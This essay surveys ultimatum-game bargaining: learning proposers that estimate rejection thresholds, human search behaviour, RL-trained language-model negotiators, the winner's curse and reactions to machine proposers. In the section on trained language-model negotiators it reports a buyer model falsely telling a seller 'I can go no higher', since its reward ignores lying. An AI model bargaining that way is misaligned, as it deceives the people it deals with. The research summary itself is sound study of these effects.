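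In a separate comparison between the agent and people, thirteen students acted as proposers against a series of 34 recorded responses, which used each threshold twice. They learned after each offer whether it had succeeded. The students earned an average of 49.56 shekels per round, and the agent earned 52.59 from the same series. (Both figures are higher than those in the table because the responders and the number of rounds were different.) In the paper's conclusion, the researchers call the agent significantly better than humans, but in the results section they concede that they cannot prove this statistically because they used only one order of responders. Assuming everyone in the series would accept half, the agent earned about 2.6 shekels more per round than a proposer who always split equally would have.

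All these tests used recorded thresholds, so they could not show how people might react to the agent as it learned, such as by becoming annoyed at a run of low offers or holding out for a better one.

### How human proposers search

Some people adjust their offers much as the agent does. Katz and Kraus asked 28 students to make offers to a series of recorded responders, then sorted the students by the pattern of their offers. Thirteen (46.4%) behaved roughly like the agent, adjusting their offers quickly at first and keeping them steadier later. Five fitted Roth and Erev's rule. Only one lowered the offer after every acceptance and raised it after every refusal, as a simpler theory of learning predicts.

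One of the thirteen students began by offering 50 and then 45, and both offers were accepted. A responder refused 35, but the next one accepted it. The student then went down to 30, 20 and 10. The offer of 10 was accepted, but three refusals followed, and the student returned to 20. Later offers were mostly 20 or 30.

Another student learned much more slowly. This student offered 10 shekels to the first 14 responders, and only one accepted, so the student earned an average of about 6 shekels per round. The student then tried 15 and 20 with little more success before moving to 40, which 10 of the next 11 responders accepted.

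Four students offered half every time. Katz and Kraus suggest that they may have wanted to be fair or been convinced that almost nobody would accept less. Their offers fit both explanations. A proposer who wrongly believes that smaller offers will be refused, and so always offers half, never sees a smaller offer accepted, so even a purely selfish person could keep offering half by mistake. In the auctions, where the other participants were plainly competitors, only one of 43 series of bids never changed.

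Brenner and Vriend (2006), in *On the behavior of proposers in ultimatum games*, tested whether proposers learn to make the offer that maximizes their own payoff. They controlled how the responders behaved, so that proposers faced a stable learning problem, and found that the proposers did not learn to make that offer. They attributed this to the difficulty of the task. Even a sensible learner may stop experimenting before reaching the best offer, because experiments are costly and the responses are noisy.

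Qi and colleagues (2022) told proposers the probability that each offer would be accepted, so they did not have to learn it. People still offered more than the payoff-maximizing amount. Poor information therefore cannot fully explain why human offers are high, and an algorithm that learns only from its payoffs will probably end up less generous than many people with the same information.

### Language models trained to bargain

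By 2026, researchers were using a similar process of trial and error to train large language models to bargain. The model negotiates the same case several times, a formula scores the outcomes, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average. The score depends mainly on the agreed terms, so no person has to judge how well the model negotiated.

Unlike in ultimatum games, the two sides here can keep talking after a refusal. But each has a private limit, such as the lowest price a seller will take, which serves as a rejection threshold. A buyer that wants to keep as much money as possible needs to find the seller's limit without driving the seller away.

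Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to buy products taken from Amazon listings. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

(B − P) / |B − C|,

where the vertical bars mean that the gap between budget and cost always counts as a positive number.

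The buyer's reward is 1 if it gets the product at the seller's cost and 0 if it pays its whole budget. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 saves the buyer $15 of a possible $20, for a reward of 0.75. Failing to reach a deal also earns 0, while offering more than the budget or breaking the required format earns −1. When the seller's cost exceeds the budget, any price the seller can accept is also above the budget and gives a negative reward, so the buyer learns to walk away. During training, the seller was another copy of the same model, and the software prevented it from selling below cost.

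At first, the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. Its opening offers fell sharply over the first 12 rounds of training, and between rounds 12 and 20 they were so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. The buyer then raised them a little, and the deal rate recovered. From round 30 onward it lowered them again, but about 90% of negotiations still succeeded. The early fall and rise resemble the behaviour of Katz and Kraus's agent, which lowers its offers until people refuse and then raises them.

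Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to increasingly skilful persuasion. The conversations did get longer while the deal rate held steady, but we would expect this whether the buyer was persuasive or the seller just gave a little ground every time the buyer asked.

One test item had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon went up to its $56 limit. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, told the seller, "I can go no higher," and got the item for $30. The claim was false, since the buyer had $26 left, but the reward depends only on the price, so lying carries no penalty.

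On 128 products held back from training, the trained buyer captured 84% of the available surplus (the gap between budget and cost) in the deals it made, compared with 24% for the untrained model. It also reached a deal in 92% of negotiations, compared with 73% for the untrained model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no special training in bargaining, captured 44% of the surplus. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer still earned more than twice the average reward that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer, but it reached a deal in only 75% of negotiations, while GPT-5.4 reached one in 91%.

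Liu and colleagues also instructed some sellers to sound desperate and plead for a higher price. The trained buyer still took 70% of the surplus from these sellers, while general-purpose models took far less. They describe the general-purpose models' weakness as "artificial empathy", something for training to overcome. For the seller, this weakness is the only part of the negotiation that resembles concern for how the seller fares.

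Much the same group then trained a seller (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*). The seller faced three buyers at once, each with a different hidden budget, and could send only seven messages in total. The buyers were copies of the bargaining model from the earlier project. The seller's reward was its profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, capped at 1.

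The trained seller learned to quote the list price and see which buyer would raise its bid toward it. In one negotiation, the product cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The seller told two buyers that it could not go below $34.99 and held the same price with the third. One buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. That buyer's budget was $38.37, so the seller got about 70% of the gains from the trade.

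Training raised the seller's average margin on completed deals from 5% to 70% of the gap between cost and list price. In 99.5% of these deals, it had picked the buyer with the largest budget without seeing the budgets. This is a crude version of estimating each person's threshold, and it shifts money in the direction the earlier calculations predict. With five buyers whose habits were less familiar, the seller's margin was 77%, but it closed only 71% of negotiations, while GPT-5.1 closed 95% with a margin of 42%.

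When a contract has several terms, a seller can gain by taking more of the existing value or by finding terms that help both sides, for example by giving way on delivery if the buyer cares more about it. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained models of four sizes to act as sellers on contracts with 7 to 10 terms. They rewarded each seller for its own benefit, penalized it if there was no deal, and tested it against two buyer models not used in training.

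At the standard learning rate (which sets how strongly each round of training changes the model), the two larger sellers made clear gains, mostly at the buyers' expense. In the negotiations that closed both before and after training, the buyers lost 88% and 93% as much as these sellers gained. When the learning rate was tripled, the buyers lost 55% and 48% as much, and the combined benefit to both sides rose. A reward that ignores the buyer can therefore produce an agent that increases the combined benefit, but this depended on the learning rate, and the buyers still did worse than with the untrained sellers.

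Aggressive openings appeared here too. Before training, the largest seller proposed specific terms in its first message in 26% of negotiations. After training at the higher rate, it did so in 99.7%, and its opening terms were much better for itself than the ones it eventually accepted. Tabacof and Joglekar say they can't tell whether the openings caused the gains, because another seller improved substantially while rarely opening this way.

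Reinforcement learning does not always produce a tougher bargainer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate recorded negotiations, which roughly doubled the share of the surplus the models captured but lowered the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up, but the gain in surplus disappeared. Playing the buyer against GPT-4.1, the smaller model captured 22% of the surplus before imitation training, 41% after it, and 20% after reinforcement learning.

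The researchers trace this to the reward. Their formula gave an outcome score of zero whether a model sensibly walked away or accepted a deal that lost it money. Since closing a bad deal scored no worse than walking away, the model learned to close deals. Liu and colleagues' buyer, by contrast, lost points for bad deals. The two projects also differ in other respects, including the models and opponents, but the difference in reward plausibly accounts for much of the contrast.

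All of these results come from negotiations with other language models, but Bergemann and colleagues mention two systems with a closer connection to people. Green and Plunkett (2022) trained an agent on records of past bargaining on eBay, and it too learned to open aggressively and bargain for longer than people do. The second system, FishBargain, negotiated with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace, but it relies on separate planning and pricing components and does not train the language model itself.

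An agent that does well against one set of software opponents won't necessarily do well against another. When Tabacof and Joglekar raised the learning rate of their smallest seller tenfold, most of its gain came from the test buyer in the same model family as the training buyers. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) found that an agent trained in isolated freight negotiations secured a match 62% of the time at first, but only 16% once it had to compete for scarce customers.

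Unlike these opponents, people also care how much the proposer would keep. The seller that accepted $30 had been given a cost and a rule against selling below it, so a first offer of $10 only used up a turn. A model that has practised only on counterparts with a fixed numerical limit has had little chance to learn when a person would refuse a profitable deal.

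## What happens when the threshold is misjudged

A selfish proposer that wants to offer no more than necessary has to know the smallest share the responder will accept. Suppose that share is 30% of the sum. If the proposer offers 31%, it gives away one percentage point more than it needed to. If it offers 29%, the responder refuses, and the proposer loses the 70% it could have kept. Guessing one point too low therefore costs the proposer about seventy times as much as guessing one point too high. The responder also loses money, getting nothing instead of 30%.

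### The safety margin

A careful proposer offers more than its estimate of the threshold, because the estimate may be too low. Suppose it estimates the threshold at 0.30 and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the true threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.35 about two thirds of the time. If it offers exactly 0.30, the true threshold is higher half the time, and the responder refuses. On average, the proposer earns 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, which is less than the 0.5 it would have earned from an equal split that the responder was sure to accept.

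If the proposer instead offers 0.39, which is 0.09 above its estimate, the responder accepts 96% of the time, and the proposer earns 0.61 × 0.96, or about 0.59, on average. This is the best it can do. The table shows the best offer for the same estimate of 0.30 and different amounts of error.

| Standard deviation of the error | Best offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average payoff | Responder's average payoff |
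|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 99% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 96% | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 91% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.46 | 0.39 |

In the last row, the proposer earns less than it would from an equal split, which is almost always accepted. The bell curve implies that about 9% of people would refuse even half, but if these people would in fact accept half and nothing less, the equal split earns 0.5 and the best lower offer earns 0.46. With an estimate of 0.30, the equal split becomes the better choice once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.11. A selfish proposer with a poor predictor should therefore split the money equally.

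But the proposer sets its margin by how large it believes its errors are, and this belief may be wrong. If it thinks their standard deviation is 0.05 when it is 0.15, it offers 0.39 and expects 4% of responders to refuse, but 27% do. This overconfidence lowers the proposer's average payoff from the 0.46 in the table to 0.44 and the responder's from 0.39 to 0.28, a loss about five times as large.

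The proposer loses little because it keeps more whenever the responder accepts the lower offer, which makes up for most of the extra refusals. The responder gets less from each deal and gets fewer deals. A proposer that considers only its own payoff therefore has a fairly weak incentive to check whether its confidence is justified, even when this matters a great deal to the responder.

### Why the best-looking offer tends to disappoint

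A proposer that has estimated the payoffs of many offers will usually pick the one with the highest estimate, and that estimate tends to be too high. Some estimates are too high by luck and others too low, and an offer is more likely to be picked if its payoff was overestimated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the same problem in experiments generally. When someone picks the treatment with the best measured average, that average tends to overstate the treatment's future results.

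This is called the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it has been observed in auctions and in managers' decisions, where it is also called the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies here that the highest of several estimated payoffs is, on average, at least as high as the best true payoff, even if each estimate is right on average. The proposer knows exactly what it would keep from each offer, so it can overestimate the payoff only by overestimating how often people will accept.

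In CORE Econ's table, for example, 60% of the American students accept an offer of 10% and 90% accept an offer of 40%, so both offers earn the proposer 54% of the sum on average. Suppose a proposer doesn't know this, tests each offer on 25 students, and adopts whichever does better. On average, the adopted offer will appear to earn about 58% in the test, nearly four points more than it does.

Most of this error comes from cases where the proposer picks the lower offer. It then believes, on average, that about 67% of students accept an offer of 10%, when only 60% do. When it picks the higher offer, it overestimates acceptance by only about two points. Estimates of a 60% acceptance rate vary more from sample to sample than estimates of a 90% rate, and the proposer also multiplies the error by the share it would keep, which is 90% with the lower offer and 60% with the higher one. So when several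 offers have similar true payoffs, a low one is the most likely to look best by luck.

Testing more people reduces this kind of error, but it may not help if the proposer's model has the wrong shape. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate overall and based on randomized data, yet the treatment it recommends achieves nothing, even though the model's estimate for that treatment is close to the best possible result. A model can be right about most treatments and still fail badly, because the decision-maker gives everyone the one treatment it is wrong about. A proposer runs a similar risk if its records consist mainly of offers of 40 to 50% and its fitted curve recommends 20%.

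### Using one population's curve on another

An acceptance curve that is accurate for one group can also be wrong for another. A proposer that learned from the American students would offer 30%. If it made the same offer to the Kenyan farmers, only 52% would accept, and it would earn 36.4% of the sum on average. It could have earned 57.6% by offering 40%, so the mistake would cost it more than a third of that income. The farmers' average payoff would fall from 38.4% to 15.6%.

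The proposer loses much less from the opposite mistake. A proposer that learned from the farmers and offered the students 40% would earn an average of 54% instead of 59.5%. The students would get an average of 36% instead of 25.5%, so they would gain more than the proposer lost.

The first mistake could easily have been worse. An offer of 10% earns nearly as much from the students as an offer of 30%, so a slightly different sample of students might have made 10% look best. Practically no farmer accepts 10%, so a proposer that made this offer in Kenya would have earned almost nothing.

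Knowing someone's nationality wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. According to CORE Econ, people in rural Missouri who played the same game were even more likely than the Kenyan farmers to refuse low offers, and almost every proposer there offered half. An agent that applied the students' curve to all Americans would have done badly in Missouri.

*Learning rules of engagement for social exchange within and between groups* (Rojek-Giffin, Lebreton and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people can learn the thresholds of unfamiliar groups. The researchers first asked 210 people which offers they would accept out of 20 units of money. Each person answered several times, once starting with nothing and other times with some money of their own, such as 10 or 20 units. People mostly wanted at least half when they started with nothing, but accepted much less when they already had money. The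 researchers treated the answers for starting amounts of 0, 10 and 20 units as three groups of responders, whose acceptance curves were similarly steep but rose at different offer sizes.

Another 420 people then acted as proposers. They saw a neutral symbol marking each responder's group, but had to find out what the group would accept by making offers. In some rounds the responders were human, and in others they were computer lotteries that accepted offers at the same rates. A selfish proposer should make the same offers to both. The proposers learned to make different offers to the three groups, but they offered the humans about 0.7 units more than the lotteries at first and 0.3 units more on average.

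This generosity affected what proposers learned. Afterwards, the researchers paid 364 of the participants for accurate estimates of how often each group accepted each offer. Participants thought the most lenient group of humans required higher offers than the most lenient group of computers, although the two behaved identically. Rojek-Giffin and colleagues explain this with a model in which proposers learn efficiently but dislike unequal splits. Such proposers rarely make low offers to people, so they seldom see a lenient person accept one.

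The difference in beliefs was modest and statistically significant only for the lenient group (p = 0.023), though that is where the model had predicted the bias would appear. The three groups differed only in how much money the responders started with, a much simpler difference than one between cultures. The direction of the error still matters, because in the researchers' simulations selfish proposers learned the lenient group's threshold more accurately and made lower offers. Proposers who disliked inequality misjudged the threshold, but this cost them only a little money, which went to their responders.

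### Predicting thresholds from fitted preferences

A proposer might hope to calculate people's thresholds from what they care about, rather than find them by trial and error. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, whose model combines spite with moral reasoning, tried this using estimates of the preferences of 96 participants in an earlier experiment by the economists van Leeuwen and Alger. They predicted how each participant would behave in a standard ultimatum game. In the earlier experiment, participants had played several games with two options per player, including six small versions of the ultimatum game.

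The model predicted an average threshold of about 3% of the sum, but a study by Brañas-Garza and colleagues had measured 33.35%. A selfish proposer that relied on the prediction might offer 5%, but nearly all of the Kenyan farmers and 40% of the American students refused even 10%.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest three reasons for the gap. About a third of the participants had a negative α, which means they were happy for the other person to get more, so the model predicts that they will accept anything. The participants also chose before knowing which role they would have, which tends to make people kinder. And the games offered only two options, which may have made refusals less likely. In the original data, 81% of participants accepted a split of 85 to 15, even though refusing would have left them with 10.

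The formula for utility probably also matters. The researchers assume that the value of money rises with the logarithm of the amount, so the first few cents are worth a lot to someone who would otherwise get nothing. For a single representative participant, they estimate an α of 0.14 and a weight of 0.22 on moral reasoning, which imply a threshold of about 1.4% of the sum. If utility were proportional to money, the same estimates would imply about 13%, though this is only a rough indication because refitting the model under that assumption would change the estimates. The choice of utility formula could therefore greatly change the offer a model recommends in one set of games, even if it barely affects how well the model fits another.

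The researchers describe the exercise as qualitative and use it mainly to find out what kinds of people refuse. It may work well for that, but a proposer needs accurate thresholds, and a model can describe people's motives sensibly while placing their thresholds 30 points too low.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Because practising on real people costs money and leaves some of them with nothing, researchers have tried simulating responders with language models. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to impersonate "a human called Jerry" and collected ten answers to each possible split of $10. They trained a responder to imitate those answers, then a proposer to play against it. The responder learned to refuse offers below $2, and the proposer settled on offering $2. When they asked GPT-4 to impersonate a Jerry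 who cared a lot about fairness, the proposer settled on a roughly equal split.

Coletta and colleagues consider the first result consistent with experiments in which people often refuse less than $3, but the proposer had settled on $2, which those experiments suggest many people would refuse. Only 10% of the Kenyan farmers accept an offer of 20% of the sum, so the trained proposer would earn an average of 80 cents from them by offering $2, compared with $5.76 by offering $4. The American students accept such an offer more often, and the proposer would earn an average of $5.20 from them by offering $2.

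Other models from that period made different mistakes. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to language models' choices and found that α was generally lower than in people, so the models accepted lower offers. Meta's Llama 2 13B, however, refused every offer. In *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-Like Decision Making*, Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 1,000 decisions from classroom games. With only plain instructions, both models were too strict. At the equal split, the acceptance rate extrapolated from lower offers was about 70% for people and 40% or less for the models. Adding examples to GPT-4's instructions made it accept everything above half, but its answers to lower offers still didn't match people's.

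These models are now very old, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) still found the problem when it tested twelve language models. In one of its two versions of the game, refusing paid the responder a guaranteed 40 points, so a responder that wants points should refuse anything below 40. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold there. Three never showed a threshold, and one of these accepted 10 points instead of the guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. Two others refused almost every offer in the ordinary version.

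Another model showed a threshold only when the payoffs changed, and it matched the usual human value instead of the 40 points that the new payoffs called for. The paper interprets this as a memorized boundary. A proposer that practised on such a model might do well in the standard game, which presumably appears many times in the model's training data, but badly in a real negotiation with different alternatives. Averaging over several models wouldn't help much, because a mixture of models that accept everything and models that refuse everything could have a realistic average refusal rate without resembling any person.

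*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for simulated responders. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 descriptions such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5" and compared its choices with those of 78,657 people in ten roles from economic games, including the ultimatum responder. Without a description, the model usually made the same one or two choices repeatedly. The researchers then combined many descriptions in the proportions that best matched the human choices, and the combined choices were very close to people's. For responders, fairness was the most useful single trait.

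This shows that a language model can reproduce the variety in human behaviour, but the researchers needed the human choices to find the right proportions. A proposer that already had those choices could estimate the acceptance curve directly. Predicting behaviour in a game the method was not fitted to is a more relevant test. Jackson and colleagues chose a description for each person based on at least four other games, then used it to predict the person's choice in the remaining one. The average error was 1.11 times that of a conventional machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in that game. Guessing that the person would do the same as a randomly chosen participant gave 1.43 times the model's error, so using the descriptions instead of guessing reduced the error by about a fifth.

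Some people were also hard to describe. For 448 of the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, no description came within 10% of the range of possible choices on average. If a proposer misjudged thresholds by 10 points on average and its errors followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 0.125. In the earlier example, this is enough to make an equal split better than any shaded offer. The 10% figure is an average over several games, so the error for responders alone may be smaller or larger. Many of the human choices also came from classroom games without payment, and people may be more willing to refuse money they would not really have received.

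### When feedback corrects the mistake

A proposer doesn't have to keep using a bad estimate. If it offers the Kenyan farmers 30% and assumes they will behave like the students, it will expect 15% of them to refuse, but 48% do. After ten offers it will probably have seen about five refusals. If the farmers accepted as often as the students, five or more refusals would happen only about 1% of the time, so the proposer should detect its error quite soon.

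Those ten offers cost the proposer about 2.1 times the sum being divided, compared with offering 40% from the start. If the sum is $10, the loss is about $21, which is little to pay for the information if the proposer expects to meet thousands of farmers. The participants in Rojek-Giffin and colleagues' experiments likewise learned to distinguish three unfamiliar groups after 12 to 24 offers to each. When there are many encounters and little money is at stake in each, even a poor initial estimate may do little lasting harm to the proposer's income.

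An employer making one offer to the only suitable candidate learns from a refusal that the offer was too low, but cannot use that information in a later offer. Its only protection against offering too little is the safety margin it adds to its estimate of the lowest offer the candidate will accept. Whether that margin is large enough depends on how well the employer judges its own uncertainty.

To correct a misjudged threshold, an agent needs replies that are reasonably independent. Five refusals from strangers are stronger evidence about a population than five refusals from relatives who have discussed the offer. If a company runs a thousand copies of the same agent, they all start with the same mistaken estimate of when people will refuse, and can make a thousand bad offers before any of them learns from a reply. Past replies are also useful only while people's thresholds stay roughly the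 same, and seeing the proposer's offers may change them.

Even under good conditions, feedback corrects low offers better than high ones, because the proposer learns so little from acceptances. Feedback also corrects the winner's curse unevenly. If the proposer keeps using an offer it overrated, new answers will lower the estimate, but it may never retry an offer that did badly in early tests by chance.

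The people who provide the feedback usually don't benefit from it. If the proposer raises its offer to 40% after ten farmers have answered, the farmers it meets later get more, but the five or so who refused 30% still have nothing. A proposer that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to make those farmers a better offer unless it could profit from another deal with them.

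## How thresholds change with the situation and the proposer

Some people are stricter than others, but everyone's threshold also depends on the particular offer and who makes it. In Rojek-Giffin and colleagues' survey, for example, people accepted much lower offers when they started with money of their own.

### What else the proposer could have offered

Suppose a proposer has 10 units to divide, keeps 8 and offers 2. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, varied which other offers the proposer could have made, and found that responders refused the same offer at different rates depending on those alternatives. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, explain that responders refused more often when the proposer had passed over a friendlier offer than when there was no sign of an unfair intention. The Fehr–Schmidt model can't account for this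 because it depends only on the final payoffs, which the alternatives don't change.

Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that someone was dividing 10 Swiss francs with them, and to rate the kindness of each division from −100 to +100. The table shows the students' average rating of an offer of 2 francs.

| Offers the other person could have made | Average rating of an offer of 2 |
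|---|---|
| Any whole number from 0 to 10 | −71.9 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | −70.6 |
| 2 or 8 | −47.7 |
| Only 2 | −31.5 |
| 2 or less | −9.1 |

The students judged the offer about as harshly when an equal split was available as when every split was possible. They were more forgiving when the only alternative was to give away 8 francs, presumably because they didn't expect the other person to accept the worse share. They still rated the offer as unkind when the other person had no choice, so the amount matters as well as the intention. The students were judging an imaginary division, and people who call an offer unkind may still accept it.

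In Falk and Fischbacher's model, the kindness of an offer is the responder's amount minus the proposer's, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how intentional the result was. For an offer of 2 out of 10, the difference is −6. If the proposer could have made a fairer offer, the multiplier is 1 and the kindness is −6; otherwise the multiplier is smaller and the same offer counts as less unkind. The responder then weighs the money against a wish to repay unkindness by reducing what the proposer gets.

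By a rough calculation, a selfish proposer that ignored the alternatives to its offer could easily misjudge a threshold by 10 points or more. A responder with an α of 0.75 has a threshold of 30%. The kindness rating for an offer made without any choice is about 44% of the rating for one chosen freely. Suppose α, the responder's dislike of being behind, shrinks in the same proportion. It then falls to 0.33, and the threshold falls to about 20%. If every alternative was worse for the responder, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 8%. These numbers are only illustrative, because ratings of kindness don't measure α.

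Refusal rates also depend on how much a refusal costs the proposer. In another experiment by the same three economists, proposers chose between an equal split and an 8/2 split. When a refusal left both players with nothing, 56% of responders refused the 8/2 split. In a second version, a refusal took 2 units from each player, and 19% refused. Refusing cost the responder 2 units in both versions, but it cost the proposer 8 in the first and 2 in the second. In the second version, the gap between the players stayed at 6 units whether or not the responder refused, so inequity aversion cannot explain the refusals, and those responders seem to have given up money simply to punish the proposer.

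Responders also consider what the proposer knew. The economists Kagel, Kim and Moser had people bargain over 100 chips, which in one version were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. Responders refused unequal divisions of the money much more often when they knew the proposer was aware of the difference.

If people realize that an automated proposer can choose any offer and has a lot of information about them, they can't excuse a low offer as the best it could do or as an honest mistake. So people might accept a lower offer from an employer who must follow a published pay scale than from a program that sets each person's pay freely.

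### What people are used to

The psychologist Alan Sanfey led one group of responders to expect fairly generous offers and another to expect low ones, and told a third group nothing. Those who expected fair offers refused significantly more of the unfair ones. Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague, and separately Herz and Taubinsky, found that people came to accept low offers once they were used to them, and became stricter after generous ones. This fits Cooper and Dutcher's finding that people were less likely to accept an offer if somebody else had just offered them more.

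Sanfey and colleagues later distinguished between the average offer people expected and how much they expected offers to vary. The average affected where people set their thresholds, while the expected variation affected how strictly they kept to them. In the logistic curve that Henrich and colleagues fitted to small-scale societies, a different average would shift the curve left or right, and a different expected variation would change its steepness. A proposer that corrected only for the average would still have the steepness wrong.

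A selfish proposer can benefit when people adapt to low offers, even if it doesn't plan for them to. Suppose a person expects 40% and accepts anything that is at least three quarters of what they expect. A proposer that predicts this offers 30%. If the person then comes to expect 30%, the proposer next offers 22.5%, and if their expectations fall again to match, it offers about 17%. The proposer only has to keep updating its estimate from recent answers, although it could also lower people's expectations deliberately.

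Real thresholds probably don't fall this far. Experienced responders in Cooper and Dutcher's data were more likely than beginners to refuse low offers, which suggests that people keep some standard that recent offers don't lower. But even partial adaptation makes the refusal rate a poor measure of how people are faring, because refusals may become rarer as people get used to bad offers, even if the offers don't improve.

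### Learning to refuse from other people

People can also become stricter by seeing what somebody else refuses. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people first answered offers of 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. They then accepted or refused offers on behalf of another responder, the Teacher, whose preferences the researchers had set. After each decision, they learned what the Teacher would have wanted. Finally, they answered offers for themselves again.

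The Teacher usually wanted to refuse offers of 10 and 30 cents. After deciding for the Teacher, participants refused 10-cent offers 14 to 18 percentage points more often than before, and 30-cent offers 12 to 14 points more often, according to the researchers' regression estimates. They had lost nothing by refusing on the Teacher's behalf, but in the last stage they lost their own money each time they refused.

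These increases may not be entirely due to the Teacher. Every participant had a Teacher who disliked low offers, so Zhang and colleagues could only compare refusals before and after, and practice alone may make people stricter. Offers of more than half provide a better test, because the Teacher wanted to refuse these for only half of the participants. That group became about 9 points more likely to refuse offers of 70 cents and about 12 points more likely to refuse offers of 90 cents, while the other group showed no significant change. Neither group became more likely to refuse an equal split, so participants had not simply got into the habit of refusing.

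Zhang and colleagues also compared models of how participants learned. A model in which participants inferred the Teacher's general attitude to inequality fitted better than one in which they learned a separate response to each offer. If people also learn this way outside the laboratory, someone who hears that a friend turned down an offer of 10% might become less willing to accept 20%.

A proposer that treats each responder as independent would miss this. It might see refusals rise among people it had never made a low offer to, and its records would not show why. Bohnet and Zeckhauser likewise found that refusals increase when responders learn how other people have played. A company bargaining with workers who talk to one another therefore faces a different acceptance curve from an experimenter who keeps participants apart.

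### When the proposer is a machine

People may respond differently to a low offer when a machine makes it, but experimental results conflict on how. Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022), in *For What It's Worth*, ran an extended ultimatum game with 480 participants. Responders chose whether to bargain with a person, a person with an AI adviser, or an autonomous AI system that acted for a passive human proposer. Most chose a human opponent, and responders demanded more from the autonomous system before agreeing to a deal.

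The researchers also paid responders for accurately predicting how their opponents would behave. Responders who expected to earn most with the human proposer usually chose the human. But the great majority of those who expected to earn most with the autonomous system still avoided it, so their aversion wasn't just a belief that the machine would offer less.

Fabian Dvorak and colleagues found a similar reaction in a larger set of experiments, described in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026). More than 3,000 people played five kinds of two-player game, including the ultimatum game. ChatGPT made some of the decisions for one player, but both players still received the money. When the other player knew this, they were less trusting and less cooperative. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports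 that responders in the ultimatum game raised their minimum acceptable offers when the proposer was a language model.

Participants expected ChatGPT to be selfish, although its choices were mostly generous and cooperative. When they weren't sure whether they faced a person or a program, they behaved as they did with people. Independent judges couldn't tell the program's choices from human ones from the numbers alone, but they could when they read its written reasons. The participants seem to have reacted to what they believed about the proposer, regardless of what it offered.

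Other experiments found little difference between human and artificial proposers. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, told some participants that an algorithm imitated people, told others that it maximized its gains, and gave a third group no explanation. In general, participants treated the algorithms like human opponents, and the explanations made no difference. If most people refused low offers to punish greed, we might expect them to demand more from an algorithm that they were told maximized its own gains.

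In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people in Japan bargained over 100 points with another person or with a GPT-based agent. Responders were about as willing to accept unfair offers from the agent as from a person. But when the agent's earnings could benefit another participant, they accepted its unfair offers significantly more often.

In this experiment the two players alternated offers over three stages, and only a refusal at the last stage left both with nothing. If they agreed at the second stage, the first proposer's points were worth 60% of their original value and the other player's 40%. Suppose the other player refuses 20 points in the first stage and the two then agree to take 50 points each. The other player's 50 points are now worth 20, so that player loses nothing by refusing. In an ultimatum game, the player would lose all 20 points. Acceptance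 rates from the two kinds of game therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

The table shows who got the artificial proposer's share in each experiment and how responders reacted.

| Experiment | Who received the machine's share | How responders reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Erlei and colleagues | The passive human proposer | Most avoided the machine and demanded more from it |
| Dvorak and colleagues | The person it decided for | They set higher minimums than for a human |
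| Ozkes and colleagues | A person in some versions, nobody in others | They generally treated it like a human |
| Fu and colleagues, agent alone | Nobody | They accepted unfair offers about as often as from a human |
| Fu and colleagues, with a beneficiary | Possibly another participant | They accepted unfair offers more often than from the agent alone |

Some of the disagreement may come from what the experimenters measured. Erlei and colleagues let responders choose their opponent, which can make a weak preference look strong. Someone who slightly prefers dealing with people will pick a person every time, but might accept the same offers from a machine if assigned to one. This can't be the full explanation, since responders also demanded more from the machine. The minimums in Dvorak and colleagues' experiments may be higher partly because people tend to be stricter when they state a threshold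 than when they answer an actual offer.

Who gets the money probably matters more. If nobody receives the machine's share, accepting a low offer doesn't leave the responder with less than another person, and refusing it doesn't punish anybody. Both should make people more lenient toward machines. If people also dislike bargaining with machines, the two effects could roughly cancel, which would explain why Fu and colleagues found no significant difference when the machine bargained for nobody.

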